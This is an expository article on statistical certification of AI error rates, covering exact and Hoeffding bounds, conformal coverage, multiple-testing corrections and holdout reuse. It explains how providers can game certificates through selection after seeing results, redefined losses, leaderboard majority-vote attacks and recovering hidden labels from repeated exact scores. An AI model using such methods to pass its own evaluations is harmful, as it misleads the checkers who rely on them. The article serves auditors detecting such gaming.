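# Reused Test Data, Multiple Testing and Unreported Analyses in Certified AI Error Rates

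## What a certified error rate claims and what a checker can recompute

A certified error rate is a statistical claim about how often an AI system makes errors, such as "at most 5% errors, with 95% confidence", accompanied by test data and a calculation that someone else can repeat. Clopper and Pearson published exact confidence limits for a proportion in 1934, and in recent years machine-learning researchers have applied such methods to neural networks, largely because they require no knowledge of what happens inside the model. However, the claim can be unsupported even when the calculation is correct, because the formula holds only if nobody used the test data to decide what to test and the calculation accounts for every test that was run.

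The provider builds or tests the system and issues the certificate. The certificate states a bound on the error rate and includes the data, calculation and declarations offered to support it. The checker, such as a regulator, customer or auditor, verifies the certificate without repeating all of the provider's work.

Suppose a provider sells a content filter, a classifier that allows or blocks each message on a website. The provider wants to certify that the filter errs on at most 5% of messages. It runs the filter on 1,000 labelled messages that were kept out of training (a holdout set) and counts how often the filter's decision disagrees with the label.

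### From an error count to a p-value

The certificate concerns the filter's risk, $R$, which is the average loss of a fixed system over the whole population of cases it will meet. The loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the true error rate. A certificate on this average alone does not rule out a higher error rate in some groups. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives the example of a 5% error rate made up of 10% for men and 0% for women.

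Nobody can observe $R$ directly, so the provider picks two numbers in advance. The target level, $\alpha$, is the highest risk the certificate allows. The failure probability, $\delta$, is the permitted chance, over the draw of the test data, that the certified bound is false. Both are 5% in this example, but they measure quite different things. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, join them in one requirement:

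$$P(R \le \alpha) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

For a filter that is already fixed, $R$ is fixed too, and only the sample of 1,000 messages is random. The requirement is then that a filter whose true risk is above 5% must have at most a 5% chance of passing on the sample drawn. This does not mean that a filter that passed has a 95% chance of being good, because that chance depends on how many of the filters providers submit are bad.

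Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, phrase the matter as a hypothesis test, with "the risk exceeds $\alpha$" as the null hypothesis, the claim that the data must refute. Suppose the 1,000 messages are independent draws from the population the filter will serve. Each message is then a toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability $R$, and the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. A filter with a risk of exactly 5% makes 50 errors on average. The probability that it makes $k$ or fewer is

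$$p(k) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{1000}{j}\, 0.05^{\,j}\, 0.95^{\,1000-j}.$$

A filter with a risk above 5% is even less likely to make so few errors than one with a risk of exactly 5% (Vovk proves this as a lemma), so the calculation at 5% covers every case in which the null hypothesis is true. This makes $p(k)$ a valid p-value, which means that when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that $p(k)$ is at or below any number $u$ is at most $u$.

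The p-value is 0.0433 with 38 errors and 0.0598 with 39, so the filter passes with 38 errors or fewer. Because errors come in whole numbers, the chance of certifying a filter whose risk is just above 5% is about 4.3%, a little under the permitted 5%.

Even an acceptable filter may well fail the test on the first attempt. A filter with a true risk of 4%, comfortably within the target, makes 38 or fewer errors in only about 41% of samples. At a true risk of 3%, the figure is about 94%. Providers with nothing to hide may therefore also be tempted to try again.

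### Why the choice of bound matters

Many certificates use Hoeffding's inequality instead of the binomial sum, since it fits on one line. If $\hat R$ is the observed error rate on $n$ cases, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 cases and a failure probability of 5% the margin is 3.87 percentage points, whatever the error count. An observed rate of 3.8% gives a bound of 7.67%, and only a filter with 11 errors or fewer would pass. Bates and colleagues present this version for illustration and go on to sharper ones. Applied to the content filter, four of their formulas give:

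| Bound | Most errors that still pass | Upper bound on the risk at 38 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | 11 | 7.67% |
| Tighter Hoeffding | 34 | 5.47% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 35 | 5.27% |
| Exact binomial | 38 | 4.95% |

All four are valid, but some need more samples than others to support the same claim. The simple Hoeffding margin is wide enough for an error rate of 50%, where counts vary most, and it stays that wide at 4%, where they vary much less. It wastes more samples as the target error rate gets lower. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) sets out tests of whether a language model understands a subject, including one that checks whether the probability of a ridiculous answer is below 0.00052. With a Chernoff bound (the "tighter Hoeffding" in the table), fewer than 10,000 samples are enough for this test. With the simple Hoeffding bound, the formula above gives about 5.5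 million, even if the model never gives a ridiculous answer.

For losses of 0 or 1, Bates and colleagues advise that the exact binomial bound "should always be used". The other formulas are useful when the loss is graded, for example when a blocked joke counts as a loss of 0.1 and a missed threat as a loss of 1. Certificates for current systems follow the same pattern. For example, *COIN* (2025), which lets a foundation model answer a question only when its uncertainty is low enough, offers both an exact binomial and a Hoeffding bound on the error rate of the answers.

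A checker should be warier of a different shortcut, the normal approximation, which takes the observed rate plus or minus two standard deviations. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, shows that it fails at low error rates, where certification most depends on it. When the sample contains no errors, the estimated variance is zero, so the interval has no width and the filter seems perfect. The exact upper bound on the error rate for no errors in 1,000 cases is 0.3%.

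### Three forms of certificate

The provider can report the test as a p-value (0.0433 for the null hypothesis that the risk exceeds 5%) or as an upper confidence bound (the risk is at most 4.95%, with 95% confidence). Both come from the same calculation. The upper bound is the largest risk at which the probability of 38 or fewer errors is still at least 5%, and it is below the target exactly when the p-value is below the failure probability. The bound is more useful to a checker whose own limit differs from the provider's. A checker who can tolerate 6%, or only 4%, can compare that limit directly with the bound, whereas the p-value applies only to the 5% limit.

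Conformal coverage is a third form, and its guarantee is weaker than it seems. Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a given probability, called the coverage. A conformal version of the content filter would return "allow", "block", or both when the case is unclear, and a message with both labels might go to a human reviewer. To build it, the provider scores how badly each of the 1,000 labelled messages fits its true label. For 95% coverage, the threshold is the 951st smallest score, since $0.95 \times 1001$ rounds up to 951. For a new message, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. The 1,000 messages now serve as a calibration set, which is a holdout set used to fix a setting of the system.

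The usual theorem guarantees coverage of at least 95% on average over new messages *and* calibration sets, but the provider has drawn one calibration set and will ship one threshold. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the theorem controls the mean of the realised coverage but not its spread. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that if the messages are independent draws and no two scores tie, the realised coverage follows a Beta distribution, which for this filter is Beta(951, 50). Its mean is just over 95%. In about 48% of calibration draws the shipped filter covers less than 95% of future messages, and in one draw out of twenty it covers less than about 93.8%.

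This is consistent with the theorem, but a checker who reads "95% coverage" as a minimum for the particular filter being checked will be wrong nearly half the time, even when the certification was done correctly.

The repair requires only a small change to the threshold. Vovk asks for coverage of at least 95% in all but a fraction $\delta$ of calibration draws, and the condition he derives contains the same binomial sum as the test above. Ordinary conformal calibration leaves 49 of the 1,000 calibration messages above the threshold. The stricter version may leave at most 38, so the provider moves the threshold from the 951st score to the 962nd. The limit of 38 comes from the shared binomial sum, and Vovk himself remarks how close his condition is to Langford's holdout bound. The higher threshold produces larger prediction sets, so the filter sends more messages to the human reviewer.

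The stricter guarantee also requires a stronger assumption, that the messages are drawn independently from one population. Average coverage needs only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the messages is equally probable. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that their textbook proves the stricter guarantee only for independent draws, because the quantiles of scores that are only exchangeable may not approach their true values as the sample grows.

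### The assumption on which everything turns

Every probability so far has been over the draw of the data, for a filter and a test that the provider fixed independently of that draw. The binomial formula depends on this independence because it treats the 1,000 messages as fresh tosses of a coin that was already chosen.

The provider may train the filter on any data and by any method. Bates and colleagues note that the training messages may even come from another population, so long as the calibration messages come from the population in which the filter will work. The provider may also use the calibration data to set a threshold where the theorem allows for that choice, as the conformal theorem does. The guarantee no longer holds if the provider uses the calibration data for choices the theorem doesn't cover. In an exercise in the same textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a provider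 with two pretrained models who keeps whichever does better on the calibration points and then calibrates it on the same points. Coverage is no longer guaranteed, even though neither model was trained on those points, because the formula no longer describes what the provider did. The certificate is therefore invalid regardless of how much the selection inflates the error.

Langford describes the test as a game in which a "Learner" tries to convince a "Verifier" that it has learned something. The only rule is that the Learner must commit to a classifier without knowledge of the test examples. He also calls independent sampling the only assumption in his model that nobody can verify. That seems right within the game, because the Verifier can see whether the Learner commits before the examples are revealed. A checker who receives only a finished file cannot verify this, so the commitment becomes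 a second assumption, which a provider can more easily break without noticing than independent sampling.

### What the file can and cannot settle

Suppose the provider hands over everything it has: the filter, the 1,000 messages with their labels, the filter's decisions, the target level, the failure probability and the p-value. The checker can then recompute:

1. the error count, by comparing decisions with labels;
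2. the p-value or the bound, from the count and the formula;
3. the decisions themselves, by running the fixed filter on the messages again, provided that its output does not vary from run to run.

Software already exists for most of this. MAPIE, an open-source Python library, has a class that takes a classifier's prediction function, labelled calibration data, a target level, a confidence level and a list of thresholds. It returns a p-value for each threshold and the thresholds that pass. A checker who uses the same inputs should get the same results. But the class has no input for other lists of thresholds the provider tried earlier.

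The checker cannot recompute three kinds of fact from the file. The first is how the provider drew the data, including whether the 1,000 messages are a random sample of the website's traffic or what remained after someone removed the "ambiguous" cases. The second is what the provider tried before, including other filters, thresholds and holdout sets. The third is whether the provider chose the threshold and the target level before or after seeing the 38 errors. The provider can declare all of these things, and the checker can look for inconsistencies but cannot verify the declarations by calculation.

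Suppose one provider fixes its filter, then draws 1,000 messages, counts 38 errors and stops. Another draws its messages first and adjusts the filter against them until the count falls to 38. Both could end up with the same filter, the same messages and the same p-value of 0.0433, and so with identical files. The p-value is valid only for the first provider, but a checker can't tell the two cases apart by recalculating from the files.

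Statisticians have long made the general point about p-values. The American Statistical Association's statement, introduced by Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) in *The ASA Statement on p values Context Process and Purpose*, warns that the validity of a conclusion "depends on more than the statistical methods themselves". One of its principles, reproduced on the legal site Schachtman Law, is that readers must at least know "how many and which analyses were conducted" and how the researchers selected the ones they reported. Cryptography alone does not remove that need. A zero-knowledge proof of evaluation can convince a checker that a hidden filter made 38 errors on the 1,000 messages, but both providers could supply such a proof.

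## Choosing the threshold, data split or model after seeing the results

If a provider tests several filters on the same 1,000 messages and submits the one with the fewest errors, it invalidates its certificate, even if it adjusted none of the filters to those messages. The binomial formula no longer applies, because the provider used the test data to choose the filter.

### What the best of twenty gains

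Suppose the provider has 20 filters, each with a true error rate of 5% (or a hair above, so that the certificate would be false), and suppose their error counts are independent. Each filter passes if it makes 38 errors or fewer, which has a probability of 0.0433. The probability that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-0.0433)^{20}\approx 0.59.$$

The provider promises at most a 5% chance of a false certificate, but the actual chance is 59%. The selected filter averages between 37 and 38 errors on the test messages, although any of these filters would average 50 on fresh messages.

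The inflation matters most for filters whose true error rate is just over the 5% limit. At a true error rate of 6%, a single filter passes in about 0.1% of samples and the best of 20 passes in about 2%. Picking the best of a modest number of candidates will therefore often certify a filter slightly over the limit, but rarely one far over it. A larger test set catches filters closer to the limit but doesn't help at the limit, because the pass mark moves towards 5% as fast as the low error rates that chance produces. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for medical indices that summarise a patient's other illnesses. The ratio of bias to standard error did not vanish as the sample grew, and a confidence interval that worked for one candidate contained the true value only 70% of the time with 100 candidates.

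Filters that a provider scores on the same messages are rarely independent, however. Most of them will be marked wrong on a sarcastic threat or a mislabelled message, so a sample with few such messages lowers the error counts of all 20 together. If the 20 filters made identical decisions, testing them all would amount to one test, with a 4.3% chance of a false pass. Under a normal approximation, the chance of at least one false pass is about 31% if the error counts have a correlation of 0.5, and about 12% if it is 0.9.

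*AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) gives an example from audits that a statistical office could run before releasing a synthetic copy of a confidential file. Four of the five candidates for California census data had almost identical results and behaved much like one candidate, so correcting for five was stricter than necessary. A checker can estimate this dependence only if the provider hands over every candidate's decisions. If it receives only the selected candidate's decisions, it has to assume the worst-case dependence.

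### The price of covering every candidate

The simplest correction assumes nothing about dependence. If the provider tests each of $K$ candidates with failure probability $\delta/K$ instead of $\delta$, the chance that any of the $K$ bounds is false is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is $\delta$. This is the union bound. In Hoeffding's formula it adds one term, so that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every candidate $i$ satisfies

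$$R_i \le \hat R_i + \sqrt{\frac{\ln K+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The margin therefore grows roughly with the square root of $\log K$ over $n$. Since the bound holds for all the candidates together, the provider may then pick any of them for any reason. For the content filter, with 1,000 messages and a failure probability of 5%, the correction gives:

| Candidates | Hoeffding margin | Most errors that still pass (exact binomial) |
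|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 points | 38 |
| 10 | 5.15 points | 32 |
| 100 | 6.16 points | 28 |
| 1,000 | 7.04 points | 24 |

Going from one candidate to 1,000 nearly doubles the margin, and restoring the original margin would take about 3.3 times as many messages. The larger margin also makes good filters fail more often. With 20 candidates, the limit is 31 errors, and a filter with a true error rate of 3% meets it in about 62% of samples, compared with 94% when the provider tests that filter alone.

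Opoku and Banahene simulated $K$ independent candidates without the correction. Each candidate had 1,000 observations, a true value of zero and an interval whose width was right for a single candidate. The probability that all the intervals contained the truth was 0.995 for one candidate, 0.926 for 10, 0.494 for 100 and 0.001 for 1,000. With the corrected width, it stayed at 0.995 or higher. The decline without the correction is close to what we would expect if each interval missed about 0.7% of the time, since $0.993^{100}$ is about 0.495. These figures count misses in both directions. If a provider submits the best-looking candidate, only misses in the flattering direction matter, and the probability of having none among 100 candidates is nearer 0.70.

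Opoku and Banahene also prove that this wider margin is unavoidable in the worst case. When the candidates are independent, no rule that puts the same fixed margin around every sample mean can cover them all with a margin that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log K/n}$. Methods such as Learn then Test can allocate the failure probability more efficiently, but they still need a declared list of settings.

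The provider can avoid the correction by choosing on one set of data and testing on another. Baghi (2026), in *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition*, does this for systems that acquire extra inputs, such as further electrocardiogram leads, before they answer. Half of the calibration cases are used to select a confidence cutoff by any method, and the other half are used to test that single cutoff once, with an exact binomial bound. For the content filter, the chosen candidate could make at most 16 errors on 500 messages, or 3.2%. The limit under the union bound with 20 candidates is 3.1%, so the two methods are about equally strict at around that many candidates. With hundreds of candidates, splitting makes the final test easier to pass, but the provider chooses the candidate using only 500 messages.

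### Which later choices inflate the error

The threshold is the setting most commonly chosen after seeing the results. Suppose the filter gives each message a harm score and blocks those above a threshold. A provider who tries 20 thresholds on the test messages and keeps the one with the fewest errors has tested 20 filters. Neighbouring thresholds make the same decision on nearly all messages, so the inflation will usually be far below the figure for independent filters, but the certificate still needs a correction.

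The main exception is a risk that can move in only one direction as the threshold rises, such as the rate of missed threats. A higher threshold lets more messages through, so the filter still misses every threat it missed before, and the count cannot fall. Consider the lowest threshold on the provider's list whose true rate is too high. Every higher threshold misses at least as many threats on the same 1,000 messages, so if any unacceptable threshold passes the test, this one must pass too, and that has a probability of at most $\delta$. The provider may therefore try a thousand thresholds and keep the most permissive one that passes, and the probability that it is unacceptable is still at most $\delta$. The risk-controlling prediction sets of Bates and colleagues rely on this property. The total error rate lacks it, because a higher threshold can also reduce the number of wrongly blocked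 messages. The error rate among answered cases, in a system that can decline to answer, generally lacks it too.

Conformal thresholds also don't need the correction, as long as the provider fixes their rank in advance. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, study question-answering services whose operators keep inspecting and upgrading them. They set a threshold at the 91st smallest of 100 calibration scores and use those same scores to certify a miss rate of at most 17.5%, with a failure probability of 1.25%. The bound is exact, but it holds for only one model. When they replaced a language model with a smaller one and kept a threshold calibrated on the old model's scores, the miss rate rose to 15.4%, against a target of 10%. When they calibrated the new model on fresh data, the miss rate was 8.9%.

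Choosing the best of several random seeds or data splits is like choosing the best of the 20 equally bad filters, because nobody expects one seed to be better than another and the best result is due to luck. A provider who reshuffles its labelled messages 20 times, retrains and tests after each shuffle, and reports the shuffle that passed has run 20 tests on partly overlapping data. In one of Opoku and Banahene's audits, three training seeds of the same generator had estimated gaps of 0.0126, 0.0168 and 0.0139 from the real data. All were below the tolerance of 0.02, but the audit certified only one of them. That certificate is sound because the bound allowed for every declared candidate and seed. A provider who tested each seed at the full failure probability and reported the one that passed could not claim a sound certificate.

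Choosing among subgroups is worse than choosing among filters, because subgroups share no messages, and shared messages make it less likely that at least one option passes by chance. Suppose the provider splits the 1,000 messages into ten groups of 100, for example by language, and the true error rate is 5% in every group. A group passes if it has at most one error, which has a probability of 3.7%. The provider then has about a 31% chance of finding at least one passing group to certify. Opoku and Banahene therefore treat each subgroup as a separate analysis, with a sample size, tolerance and bound that the auditor fixes beforehand.

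The same problem arises when a rule that depends on the data selects the cases. In experiments on drug properties, *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) finds that ordinary conformal sets lose coverage on compounds that such a rule selects by their predicted scores. Baghi describes an easily overlooked version, in which a calibrated threshold decides both which group a case joins and how the system treats it there. Coverage fell only from 0.901 to 0.888 on a benchmark of video clips, but it fell to 0.45 in a synthetic sweep. He also constructs an example in which coverage is zero, because a case joins the group when its score exceeds the threshold and the prediction set then excludes every answer whose score exceeds the threshold.

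A change in the loss definition is hard to correct for because there is no natural list of possible definitions. If the provider wrote down two in advance, say with a blocked joke counting as 0.1 or as 1, they count as two candidates. Opoku and Banahene show that no fixed margin helps without such a list. Someone free to choose any bounded loss after seeing the sample can choose one that is 0 on every sampled case and 1 on every other, so the observed average is 0 and, for a continuous population, the true average is 1. No real provider would be so crude, but one with 41 errors could reach the limit of 38 just by deciding that three of them were "ambiguous".

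A provider can, however, safely choose the target level after seeing the results if the failure probability is fixed. For example, a provider that hoped to certify 4% but gets 38 errors has an upper bound of 4.95%, so it can certify 5% instead, and that claim is false only if the bound is. Choosing the failure probability after seeing the results is not safe. With 40 errors, the p-value is 0.081, which fails at 95% confidence but passes at 90%. A provider that falls back on 90% whenever 95% fails will certify a filter whose true error rate is at the limit in about 8% of samples.

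Resetting the certified allowance for misses from case to case is also unsafe if it is done after the outcome is known. Dubey and Huo simulated a monitor that raises an alarm when misses exceed the allowance. When the allowance was set after each outcome, the false-alarm rate was 15.0%, against a budget of 5%. With six schedules that fixed the allowance before each case, the rate stayed between 2.3% and 2.9%.

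Whether the provider may choose the bound after seeing the results depends on the loss. For a 0-or-1 loss, each of the four bounds for the content filter sets a limit on the same error count. The most favourable is always the exact binomial limit of 38, which is valid by itself, so choosing it afterwards doesn't raise the failure probability. With graded losses, one bound may depend on the variance while another does not, and either can be tighter on a given sample. Picking the better of two can then up to double the failure probability. In the second round of Opoku and Banahene's audits, the bound they had specified in advance certified one simple generator in all four tests, whereas another valid bound certified no candidate in any of them. They forbid choosing the bound after seeing which one passes, which is stricter than the binomial case requires but sensible for graded losses.

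A provider can also decide when to stop collecting data after seeing the results. Suppose a provider fails the test on 1,000 messages, labels 1,000 more and applies the ordinary test to all 2,000, where the limit is 83 errors. Each test has a false-pass probability of about 4.3%, and the chance of passing at least one is about 7%. The increase is modest because the second test reuses the first 1,000 messages. But if the provider can keep adding messages and retesting indefinitely, a filter with a true error rate of exactly 5% is certain to pass eventually.

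Stopping rules also affect monitoring after release. Dubey and Huo ran two classical alarm methods for 20,000 queries with thresholds calibrated for 5,000. False-alarm rates reached 19% to 27%, compared with the allowed 5%. Bounds that stay valid at every sample size avoid this, but the provider has to adopt one before it starts looking at the data.

### Picking the model with the smallest prediction sets

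Users of conformal prediction want small sets, since a filter that returns both "allow" and "block" hasn't made a decision. A provider with several models will tend to keep the one with the smallest sets on the calibration data. This can void the coverage guarantee, as with the two pretrained models in Angelopoulos and colleagues' exercise. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem.

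This happens because the threshold varies by chance with the calibration messages. If a model happens to do unusually well on those messages, its threshold comes out too low. Its sets are then small, but they miss the true answer too often on future messages. A provider who selects for small sets is therefore partly selecting for thresholds that are too low.

Dubey and Huo isolated this effect by simulating equally good candidates with 200 independent calibration scores each and a target miss rate of 10%. They kept the candidate with the lowest threshold. The average miss rate was 10.0% with one candidate, 12.5% with five, 14.2% with 20 and 15.9% with 100. When they calibrated the chosen candidate on fresh data, the average stayed at about 10% regardless of the number of candidates. The same calculation for the content filter, with 1,000 calibration messages and 20 equally good models, gives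 average coverage of about 93.6% instead of 95%.

Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, cite a limit on the damage that Yang and Kuchibhotla derived. For $K$ models, $n$ independent calibration cases and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, coverage after picking the smallest sets is at least

$$1-\alpha-\frac{\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln(2K)}+\tfrac13-\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt n}}{\sqrt n}.$$

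The formula again contains the square root of $\log K$ over $n$. For the content filter with 20 models, it guarantees only 89.7%, so it allows a loss of more than five points, almost four times the loss in the calculation with equally good models.

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Liang and colleagues measure the loss of coverage in regression problems with 300 features, where each candidate model uses a random tenth of them. The target coverage is 90%. In one setting with 100 calibration cases, uncorrected selection gave coverage of 88.3% with two models, 85.0% with 50, 82.9% with 200 and 81.5% with 1,600. With 1,600 models, the chosen intervals were also 18% narrower than those of the best single model, but this was not a real improvement because it came from the lost coverage. With 200 models, coverage rose from 80.0% with 50 calibration cases to 87.9% with 600.

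The loss of coverage can be small on real data. Liang and colleagues used 500 calibration cases to choose among 400 models of protein structure, and coverage was 88.1%. One plausible reason is that real candidates share training data and make similar errors, and some are clearly better than others, so the choice depends less on luck.

Calibration labels can also distort a score even when no one is choosing between models. *Calibration Count Reuse* (Chopra, 2026) examines scores that use the number of calibration cases in each class. Each calibration case adds one to the count of its own class, but a new case does not. If a higher count makes a class look more plausible, calibration cases fit their labels slightly better than new cases will, and the threshold comes out too strict. If it makes the class look less plausible, the threshold errs on the safe side and the guarantee still holds.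 In tests on three image datasets with an average of two calibration images per class, the harmful direction gave coverage of 87% to 89% instead of 90%. With six or 20 per class, Chopra could not distinguish coverage from 90%. Chopra also constructs an artificial population in which a perfectly accurate classifier has coverage of 0.27%, so the loss in other systems could be much larger than in these image tests.

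Several remedies restore coverage after a choice of model. The provider can lower the permitted miss rate by the loss in the formula, but on the protein data this raised coverage to 99.2% and made the intervals about 40% wider than the best single model's. With 100 calibration cases it produced infinite intervals. Choosing the model on half the cases and calibrating on the other half gave 90.2% coverage, with intervals 3% wider than the best model's. Liang and colleagues' own method reached 89.9%, with intervals about 1% wider. It needs no split because it includes the new case when selecting the model, trying each possible answer for that case in turn, so the new case influences the choice as much as any calibration case does. Hegazy and colleagues instead make the selection stable, which limits how much the choice can depend on the calibration data.

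*Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that if a provider selects among $M$ rules on $r$ independent calibration samples and then calibrates the selected rule on fresh data, coverage is exactly as promised. The selected rule's sets may still be larger than those of the best rule on the list, by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log M/r}$. Searching many rules with too little data can therefore leave the provider with larger sets, but it doesn't weaken the checker's guarantee.

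## Repeated queries to one holdout set

The union bound covers filters that the provider could have listed before seeing any results. Most providers instead test a filter, look at the score and use it to decide what to build next. Each of these later tests is an adaptive query, meaning that the provider chose it in light of earlier results. Adaptive queries can do far more damage than the same number of tests fixed in advance. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that hiding the test set doesn't remove the problem, because the provider still learns about the set from the scores.

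### A majority vote of coin tosses

Suppose the checker keeps the 1,000 labels secret and tells the provider only the accuracy of each classifier it submits. The provider submits $k$ classifiers that choose "allow" or "block" at random for every possible message. Their true accuracy is 50%, but on the 1,000 messages, by luck, some score 51% or 52% and others 48% or 49%. The provider reverses every decision of the classifiers that scored below 50%, so all $k$ now score at least 50%. It then submits one more classifier, which decides each message by a majority vote of these $k$.

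The score of a random classifier on $n$ messages has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$. Its average distance from 50% is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times that, or $1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$. After the reversals, each classifier is therefore right about any given holdout message with probability $1/2+1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$, which is 51.26% for 1,000 messages. The classifiers vote independently, so the number of correct votes exceeds $k/2$ by $k/\sqrt{2\pi n}$ on average, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt k/2$. Dividing the first by the second gives

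$$\text{expected holdout accuracy}\approx\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. On a new message the votes are still coin tosses, so the true accuracy stays at 50%.

| Random classifiers submitted | Holdout accuracy of the majority vote | Holdout accuracy of the best single classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 52% |
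| 100 | 60% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 56% |

The last column shows the effect of selection alone. The best of 1,000 random scores lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, and one standard deviation is 1.58 points.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a version of this attack on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. Their attacker discards the worse half of the classifiers instead of reversing them. By the same reasoning, this gives about 71% after 1,000 queries. They ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score. The score on those 4,000 was strongly biased, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%.

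### Why feedback costs so much more

Only one of the 1,001 queries in this example, the majority vote, is adaptive. The provider could have listed the 1,000 random classifiers beforehand, so the union bound holds for them, with a Hoeffding margin of about 7 points. The bound does not cover the majority vote, which depends on the answers to the earlier queries, and its measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by 29 points.

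A valid union bound must include every classifier the provider might have submitted if the scores had been different. Each of the $k$ scores leads the provider either to keep a classifier or to reverse it, so there are $2^k$ possible majority votes. The term $\ln K$ in the margin then becomes $k\ln 2$, and the margin grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. For the content filter, the margin is 19 points after 100 queries and 59 points after 1,000, by which time the bound is useless. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, give the count for any provider with a fixed strategy. An exact score on $n$ messages can take $n+1$ values, so the provider's $k$th submission could be any of up to $(n+1)^{k-1}$ classifiers.

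The method used on coin tosses also works with real filters. Suppose the provider has two filters, each with a true error rate of 6%. Each makes 60 errors on the holdout set. Both get the same 10 messages wrong, and each gets another 50 wrong that the other gets right, so they disagree on 100 messages. The provider builds mixtures of the two filters. In each mixture, a coin toss for each message determines which filter the mixture follows. A mixture makes 60 errors on average. If one makes more, the provider switches it to the other filter on every message. The final filter follows the majority of the mixtures.

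This repeats the coin-toss example with 100 messages instead of 1,000. The expected number of errors falls to the pass mark of 38 after about 55 queries and to about 31 after 100, but the true error rate is still 6%. Picking the best of 100 independent filters with that error rate would produce a pass only about 10% of the time.

### Recovering the hidden labels

The majority vote uses only whether each score was above or below 50%. The exact score contains more information, and Opoku and Banahene measured how much an analyst can learn from it. Their analyst knows which records are in the protected set but not their labels, which are either +1 or −1. Each query assigns +1 or −1 to every record at random, and the answer is the average product of these signs and the hidden labels. This equals twice the accuracy of a random classifier, minus one. Every answer is a linear equation in the unknown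 labels, so with enough equations the analyst can solve for all of them.

With 400 records and a least-squares solver, the analyst recovered 64% of the labels on average after 40 queries and 84% after 200. The majority vote would get about 60% and 71% with the same numbers of queries. The analyst recovered every label in half of the runs after 360 queries and in all runs after 400.

A linear program needs fewer queries than least squares because it uses the fact that the labels lie between −1 and +1. With 200, 400 and 800 records, it recovered every label in at least 90% of runs when there were 55% as many queries as records, and in all runs at 60%. At 60%, 600 exact scores would reveal all 1,000 labels of the content filter's holdout set. The provider could then pass with no errors by submitting a lookup table that returns the right answer for those messages and "allow" for everything else.

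Opoku and Banahene also tested less precise answers:

| Change to each answer | Queries needed for exact recovery, as a share of records |
|---|---|
| Rounding to steps of $0.1/\sqrt n$ | 55% to 60% |
| Rounding to steps of $0.3/\sqrt n$ | 70% |
| Rounding to steps of $1/\sqrt n$ | At most 1 run in 20 succeeded, up to 120% |
| Random noise with standard deviation $0.3/\sqrt n$ or more | At most 1 run in 20 succeeded, up to 120% |

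For 1,000 messages, the three rounding steps correspond to about 0.16, 0.47 and 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. Reporting scores to one decimal place would therefore hardly slow the analyst. Opoku and Banahene conclude that limiting the number of queries is not enough, because the precision of the answers times their number is what matters. They advise treating a protected set as used up after about $n/2$ adaptive queries with exact answers.

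That seems too generous for an error-rate certificate, since the two 6% filters needed only about 55 queries on 1,000 messages. A provider can also exploit a holdout set without recovering its labels exactly. If the checker rounds every accuracy to steps of 1.6 points, a provider who ignores the random classifiers that round to 50% and takes a majority vote of the rest will still score about 81% after 1,000 queries. Blum and Hardt prove that errors of up to $1/\sqrt n$ in the reported scores still leave a bias of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. Noise can protect a holdout set, but only if someone calculates how many queries the noise allows.

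### Why ordinary reuse often does less harm

These attacks show that feedback from repeated queries can cause overfitting, but two large studies from 2019 found much less of it in practice than the worst case allows.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had been using intensively for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested existing models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

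The drop could reflect severe overfitting, or the new images could be harder. Recht and colleagues split it into an adaptivity gap from fitting models to the old test set, a distribution gap from differences between the old and new images, and random sampling error. Sampling error could explain only about one point. To distinguish the other two, they compared models of different quality. If researchers had been fitting the old test set more and more closely, the later models' gains should have shrunk on the new images. Instead, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. The models' ranking also stayed almost exactly the same. Recht and colleagues concluded that most of the drop came from slightly harder images.

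Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later strengthened that conclusion. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), they found a bias in how the replication had matched the quality of the old and new ImageNet images. After they corrected it, only about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

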